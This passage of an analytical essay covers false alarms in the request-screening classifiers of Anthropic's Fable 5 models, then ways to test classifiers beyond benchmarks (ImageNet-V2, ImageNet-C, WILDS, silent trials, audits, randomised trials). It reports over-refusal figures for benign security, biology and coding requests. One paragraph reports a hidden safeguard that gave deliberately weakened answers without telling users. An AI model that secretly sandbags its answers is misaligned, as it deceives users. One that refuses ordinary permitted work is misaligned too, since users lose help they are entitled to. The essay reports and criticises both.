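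Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false alarm rate. The figure also counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a single flag, the rate would be 0.25% of requests, still five times the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 test.

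Security researchers complained immediately. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, which may be why this happened. A harmless request to summarise an article can therefore be flagged for the article's contents.

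The classifiers also affected benchmark scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The higher score measures Fable 5's ability, but a scientist would often have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic changed the classifiers several times over the summer. It suspended the model on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in the safeguards. It restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

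Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. It also said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not give the share missed.

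Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But Anthropic's system card for the model, which documents its safety tests, describes a safety margin that was widened because the model was better at hacking. Both can be true if the new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

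Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. When it detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user, which caused a backlash within hours (Fortune, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it reversed the policy within 48 hours. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison, the company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false alarms, but were "the wrong tradeoff". Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so a developer that hides its flags has less evidence of how often they are wrong.

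### Legitimate requests that look harmful

Anthropic intended some of the blocks that frustrated professionals. It divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. It aims to block high-risk dual-use requests, such as those for help with penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. If the classifier stops a penetration tester, Anthropic can count the flag as correct even though the tester meant no harm. A false alarm rate based on these categories therefore understates how many legitimate users the classifier stops.

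Even a better classifier cannot always tell an attacker from a defender, because both can send exactly the same words. In biology, for example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so they may send the same requests as someone who wants to cause harm with it. The eye classifiers had the same problem when a healthy eye and a diseased one produced identical photographs.

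Information about the user can help distinguish such cases. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give approved security professionals fewer restrictions. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic also considers signals about whether an account is trustworthy.

Other false alarms seem avoidable. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models responded to biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of benign ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of benign ones. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, so Sonnet's extra refusals of benign sequences may have brought little benefit. However, a model may refuse a toxin sequence without recognising it as a toxin, and the refusal may not come from a separate classifier.

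### The case for accepting false alarms

Anthropic argues that false alarms are worth accepting because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. A researcher at a security startup similarly argued to TechCrunch for starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them over time.

The argument can justify a very large number of false alarms. In the invented example, a false alarm rate of 0.05% stops 500,000 legitimate requests per billion. If each takes two minutes of the user's time, valued at $50 an hour, the total cost is about $830,000. Suppose that each of the 9,500 harmful requests caught had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster costing $100 billion. Blocking them would prevent an expected $950 million in damage, more than 1,000 times the cost of the false alarms.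 But the conclusion depends on that chance, which nobody can measure. If it were one in a billion, the benefit would be only $950,000, about equal to the cost of the false alarms.

Google DeepMind's choice of thresholds involves a similar judgement. Kramár and colleagues gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. This weighting can still treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates rather than individual errors. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, missing one harmful request counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

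Some false alarms also do more harm than two minutes of lost time. A blocked security engineer may leave a flaw unfixed, and a blocked biologist may lose weeks of work on a treatment. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. False alarms could make misuse easier to miss if they drive users to a model with weaker screens.

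### Why nobody can count the attacks prevented

An eye-screening programme can follow patients to see who lost their sight, but a developer that blocks a request usually can't find out what the user would have done with the answer. The user may have been a student or a novelist. A user who did intend harm might have given up anyway, failed at a later step or found the same information elsewhere.

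Like school shootings, the attacks that the screen is meant to prevent are too rare for their absence to show that it works, or for a randomised trial to measure its effect. A trial would also have to leave some users unscreened, exposing the public to the risk of such attacks.

Developers can't easily measure how many harmful requests their classifiers miss, either. In the invented example, the classifier misses 500 harmful requests per billion, about one in every two million unflagged requests. To find ten of them, reviewers would have to read about 20 million requests, which would take about 56,000 hours at ten seconds each. A language model could read them instead, but its mistakes would affect the count.

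Sharma and colleagues estimated the benefit with a simple model instead. They assumed that, with the classifiers in place, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a harmful project. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and an attacker who could learn the missing steps elsewhere would have a better chance. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative rather than a precise estimate.

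Developers can at least examine the requests they flag. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and find false alarms, and it asks users to report mistaken blocks. Users have a reason to complain about false alarms, but nobody reports the attacks a screen prevents, so most of the feedback favours looser screens. The Amazon report in June pushed Anthropic towards a stricter screen, but it came from researchers testing the safeguards rather than from an actual attack.

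## Ways to test a classifier closer to its use

Researchers can measure the effects of most classifiers if someone pays for it, but nobody can count the attacks that a request screen prevents. A laboratory can cheaply run a classifier overnight on a new set of test pictures. A randomised trial is expensive and can take years, but it also tests the cameras, the staff and the patients' responses.

### New pictures collected the same way

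The simplest check on a benchmark score is to repeat the benchmark with new examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). In ImageNet's main contest, classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave crowd workers the original instructions, and built a test set of 10,000 pictures, now called ImageNet-V2.

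Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original pictures dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models barely changed.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than the older ones did. If researchers had fitted their models to the test by tuning them against the same ImageNet pictures for years, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of them, the models almost regained their original scores.

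Other benchmarks show the same two patterns. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on evaluation and found that a decade of reuse caused little or no overfitting on several popular test sets. They also cite translation systems that scored up to twice as high on test sets that left out certain kinds of poor translation.

Repeating a benchmark can show how much a score depends on how the examples were chosen and cleaned. It shows little about how the classifier would perform in a different setting, because the designers try to keep everything else the same.

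### Artificial noise and blur

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used software to damage ImageNet's test pictures in 15 ways, including blur, fog, snow and heavy compression. Each kind of damage has five strengths, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 versions of every picture. For each kind of damage, they compare a classifier with AlexNet:

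corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same strengths)

They average this over the 15 kinds of damage and express it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later model, scored 76.7. It made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones.

The formal definition of robustness behind ImageNet-C weights each kind of image damage by how often it occurs in the world, but the benchmark gives all 15 kinds equal weight. A buyer should therefore reweight the results for the site where the classifier will be used. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of clean pictures and 40% of blurred ones, and another on 12% and 25%. The first makes fewer errors overall at a clinic where 5% of pictures are blurred and the rest are clean (11.5% against 12.7%),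 but the second makes fewer if 20% are blurred (14.6% against 16%).

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier changes its label as a picture shifts or tilts slightly from one frame to the next. Accuracy on separate pictures does not measure this kind of instability, which contributed to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

Damaging images artificially lets researchers change one thing at a time, which is hard to do in a working clinic. But a classifier that withstands this damage may still fail when the hospital or the camera changes.

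### Other hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the test examples differ from the training examples in ways that occur in practice. The table gives five results from the paper. The figures are percentages, except those for animal species, which are scores from 0 to 100 that combine missed and false identifications.

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data |
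|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | 93.2 | 70.3 (new hospital) |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 47.0 | 31.0 (new cameras) |
| Finding heads of wheat in field photographs | 63.3 | 49.6 (new continent) |
| Classifying land use from satellite images, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 (later years) |
| Detecting toxic comments | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 (worst group) |

Accuracy can drop in a new place because the pictures there are harder for any classifier, rather than because they are unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, so the heads are harder to separate. To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on pictures from the new continent and tested both models on the same kind of picture. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so harder pictures can't explain the gap. In a similar check on the tumour slides,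 they moved one of the new hospital's slides into the training data. Accuracy on that hospital's other slides rose markedly, so unfamiliarity was at least part of the cause of that drop too.

The table can't show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because the researchers chose datasets on which accuracy fell sharply. They left out several real shifts that caused no large drop, including one in which models recognised objects on roads in different places.

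### When a better score carries over

A buyer may not need to know exactly how accurate each classifier will be in a new setting if the one that scores best on familiar data will also be the best there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* by comparing the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data. In nine of the ten comparisons they list, accuracy on familiar data accounted for at least 94% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data, after a standard rescaling.

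The tumour slides were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from known hospitals ranged in accuracy at a new hospital from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so those scores would be almost no help to a hospital choosing between them.

Models that score higher on an ordinary test can even perform worse in other settings. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features then cause errors when they vary in a new setting.

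*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested whether ImageNet scores still help people choose between strong models. It ran 46 models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope. The rank correlation between ImageNet and BioBench scores was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, it fell to 0.42.

For example, two of the models, DINOv2 and AIMv2, both scored 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, a model built for biology, matched DINOv2's ecology average with only 80.0% on ImageNet. Stevens estimates that ImageNet puts two models from the top group in the wrong order about 30% of the time. That estimate uses a formula for a different measure of correlation, and the usual conversion gives about 36%.

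So ImageNet scores lose some of their predictive power above 75%. Part of this drop is expected, because any correlation tends to weaken when only the top of the range is included. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes 0.55. Even so, a conservation group has little reason to rely on ImageNet, because testing a large model on the ecology tasks takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

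Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a classifier can recognise when an input is unlike anything it was built for. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that this ability improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined as accuracy rose further. A developer who wants a classifier to pass unfamiliar cases to a person has to test separately whether it recognises them.

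### The model and the product

Most tests of language models send questions through a programming interface (API), which lets software query the model directly. Most people instead use a chat website or app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether results differ between the two.

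Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks covering knowledge, social bias and flattery. They submitted the two copies of each question within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time, turned off memory, and repeated every question five times.

Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were more consistent. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on a test of flattery, in which the researchers gave the model two versions of a personal dispute with the moral roles reversed and checked whether it sided with the writer both times.

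The order of the systems also changed. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and chat results averaged 0.52. The ranking was least reliable where the systems were nearly tied. The correlation was 0.11 on a knowledge test where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where they ranged from about 12% to 63%.

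Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as those in the chat products, but the gap in accuracy stayed the same. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the API and the chat products used the same model. A developer looking for the cause would need to know whether they did, but users of the chat products get the weaker answers either way.

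The companies have since released newer models, so these figures are dated. Testing through the chat product also leaves out real users. The average gap of 3.4 points is small compared with the drop of about 60 points in the Oxford study, when members of the public used chatbots to identify an illness.

### Local validation

A hospital can test a classifier on its own past cases before installing it. This shows how the classifier performs with that hospital's equipment and patients, and which threshold suits them. Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

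Small local tests can mislead, however. If a clinic tests 200 patients and 5% have the disease, it has ten true cases. If the classifier finds nine of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Narrowing the interval to roughly five points either way would take about 140 true cases, or 2,800 patients. The clinic could reach 140 sooner by adding known cases from its files, but the measured positive predictive value would then be too high, and the known cases may be the obvious ones.

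Choosing settings on a small sample can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways to correct classifiers that rely on misleading features. In all but one dataset, it used only two examples of each rare group to choose the settings, and the scores on those examples greatly overstated performance on new data. This can easily happen by chance. If 50 versions of a classifier guess at random between two labels, about 12 of them will get both examples right. A hospital that sets its classifier's threshold on one group of patients should therefore measure accuracy on a different group.

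### Silent trials and rejected inputs

Stored cases may be cleaner or more complete than those that arrive on a busy day. In a silent trial, the classifier receives live cases, but the staff handling them don't see its output. Researchers record each output and its time, wait for the true answer, and compare the classifier with what staff decided and when. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's revised sepsis model this way. A trial at the Manzana wind farm recorded simulated turbine stops, and Anthropic ran its request screen on real traffic without blocking anything.

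A silent trial can show how many flags staff would receive and whether the flags would come early enough to help. It also prevents alerts from influencing the reference standard, which may have happened in the study of Epic's revised model at four health systems.

A correct flag can count as a false alarm if staff never suspected the illness, as in the sepsis studies. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving a random sample of patients the same definitive test, whatever the staff or the classifier concluded.

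A silent trial also leaves out people's reactions. When the Thai eye system rejected a photograph, a nurse could take another, but in a silent trial the nurse doesn't see the rejection and has no reason to. The rejection rate may therefore be higher than it would be in actual use. The trial also can't show whether staff would ignore the system's flags.

Researchers who test a classifier in a clinic should count the inputs it rejects, because these can change the result a great deal. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, the classifier rejects the photographs of 20, and it flags 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity on usable photographs is 95%. If nobody follows up the rejected patients, the programme detects 76 of the 100. If a specialist examines all 20 and misses none, it detects 96. A health official who sees only the 95% can't tell which of these results to expect.

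### Audits after release

Cameras, patients and software change after installation, so one successful test is not enough. An operator can send a random sample of recent cases to experts every few months, as in the audit of Google's eye system in India.

The sample has to include items that the classifier did not flag. Experts who review only the flags can calculate the positive predictive value, but they never find a missed case. Misses are hard to find even in a proper sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have a condition, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It leaves 9,075 people unflagged, 50 of whom have the condition. A random sample of 500 unflagged people has about a 6% chance of containing none of the 50.

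Auditors can estimate the number of misses more precisely by oversampling people whose scores fell just below the threshold. If 40 of the 50 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged people with the highest scores, the auditors could sample 250 people from that group and 250 from the rest, then weight the results by the size of each group. This would reduce the typical error in the estimated number of misses from about 29 to 21, roughly as much as doubling the size of a simple random sample would.

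Some methods estimate accuracy without expert labels. *ALSA* (2025) uses the classifier's raw output scores, and its average error stayed below ten percentage points on every dataset tested. That is too imprecise to distinguish 90% accuracy from 82%, but it could prompt an operator to order an audit early. *ALSA* acknowledges that no method of this kind can guarantee a correct estimate in all conditions. Concept shift, such as a new definition of a disease, would leave the scores unchanged.

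### Trials of the whole arrangement

An audit measures how well a classifier sorts cases, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the people affected if the classifier hadn't been used. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. In medicine, staff who see alerts for one patient may also treat the next patient differently, so many trials randomise wards, clinics or days instead of patients.

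This makes a trial larger, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. Statisticians estimate the effect with a simple formula:

effective number of patients = actual number / [1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × similarity]

Here "similarity" means the correlation between patients at the same clinic. With 20 clinics of 100 patients each and a correlation of only 0.02, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

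Researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they see the results. If a classifier has no effect and a trial checks ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. An outcome that the classifier affects directly, such as the time to a radiologist's report, is easy to measure but may not matter to patients. In LungIMPACT, the classifier shortened that time but not the wait for a diagnosis.

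Trials often need far more patients to measure more important outcomes, such as death. A trial that randomises patients needs about 3,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. If only 1% of patients die, it needs about 35,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction.

A trial gives the most direct evidence that an arrangement works, but it usually can't show which part was responsible. The result may not hold at another hospital or for the next version of the software. Most trials are also too small to measure how often rare disasters happen.

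### Twenty-eight deployments

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* argues that developers of generative AI should measure what people can do as a result of using it. Its 28 cases include Epic's first sepsis model and a coding assistant that put known kinds of security flaw in about 40% of its solutions. It groups most of the failures into three types: developers measured a convenient substitute for what they wanted, measured only short-term performance, or reported an average that hid poor results for particular groups.

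The paper defines utility as a person's ability after using the system minus their ability before. The result depends on what "before" means. Suppose a programmer could finish six tasks a day before getting an AI assistant. A year later, she finishes eight with it but only five without it. The assistant now adds three tasks a day, but her own ability has fallen by one. A test of assisted work would show only the gain. The assistant may not have caused the fall, so researchers would need to compare her with similar programmers who had no assistant.

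The cases are useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but the paper doesn't explain how they were selected and gives the total as 24, 25 or 28 in different places. Some are not really deployments. For instance, the entry on AI-written summaries relies on research into memory and concludes only that such summaries "plausibly degrade" learning.

### Should benchmarks resemble use?

Some researchers want to rebuild benchmarks around the settings in which people use AI. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that distribution shift results from changes in how people create and collect data. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may fail on a cow on a beach. People can't learn from a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of pictures that they should photograph cows on beaches, but someone who knows about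 cows might think of it. Groh recommends that designers specify who produces the data, where and why, and then keep collecting new test data to that specification.

Others defend artificial tests. The psychologist Douglas Mook made the best-known argument in his 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*. One of his examples was Harry Harlow's experiment with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a wire one supplied the milk. Monkeys never meet such dummies in the wild, but the experiment did not need to resemble the wild to test the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them.

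The same reasoning supports many benchmarks. If developers change only the training method and the score rises, they have learned something about the method. In a hospital, the patients and staff would change too, so nobody could tell what caused the improvement.

Field results are also expensive and can soon be out of date. When the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model was published in 2021, its newest patient records were more than a year and a half old, and Epic released a new version of the model the next year. Field results can be as hard to apply to other settings as benchmark scores. The faster diagnosis in the radioX trial, for example, probably depended on same-day scans that few other hospitals can offer.

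*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* replies that the cost of testing should be weighed against the harm it prevents. This is reasonable, but it assumes the tests would have prevented the harm. The paper also argues that harder benchmarks can't correct a badly chosen goal. Its example is health software that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs and enrolled too few Black patients. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved that problem.

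The paper proposes using simulated users to make field testing cheaper, provided researchers first check them against data from real deployments. This check is essential because simulated patients in the Oxford study poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

Which side is right depends on the decision. A laboratory choosing between training methods needs a controlled test that it can repeat every day, while a hospital deciding whether to install a product needs to know what will happen when it is used there. Mook's argument doesn't justify a company quoting a benchmark score to that hospital, because the company is using the score as a prediction.

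### What has to be true for a score to support a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to judge such predictions. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a psychological test, and ask what else must be true for a score to support a given conclusion. The table summarises their five kinds of conclusion. The last column, which is not from their paper, applies them to a clinic considering an eye classifier.

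| Conclusion | What must be true | What the clinic could check |
|---|---|---|
| The score will hold for new cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the classifier, randomly drawn and numerous enough | Whether the developer tuned the classifier on the test photographs |
| It will hold on other relevant benchmarks | Results are stable across similar data and tasks, and one measure is informative about others | Results from other cameras and hospitals |
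| It reflects ability at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, its examples represent the categories, and its measure reflects success | Whether the test included poor photographs and every grade of disease |
| The best score is the best anyone could achieve | Developers have tried varied models with enough data, and the inputs contain the relevant information | Whether a second photograph would help |
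| People should act on the score by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects | Whether eye doctors could see everyone the rule would refer |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion can fail if any one step fails. A buyer should therefore examine the weakest step first. More evidence that a classifier works well on clear photographs is of little use to a clinic whose photographs are often blurred.

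When they apply the conditions to ImageNet, they find good support for conclusions about which model is better, but weak support for conclusions about how accurate a model will be elsewhere. They also criticise a common scoring rule that gives a classifier full marks if any of its five guesses is correct. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" get full marks, while a classifier that names two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog can get none.

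In their second case, a 2017 challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using surveys of about 4,200 families. The best score for school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Later interviews with 40 of the children and their families found influences that the surveys had missed, such as support from people outside the immediate family. A poor score may therefore mean that the inputs lack information, rather than that the outcome is unpredictable. In that case, it makes sense to collect better inputs before building another model.

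The conditions for a decision are the hardest to check with a benchmark. A fair, well-chosen referral rule could still achieve little if patients can't travel to the eye clinic. Before relying on it, the clinic would have to try the rule with its own staff and patients and count how many follow it.
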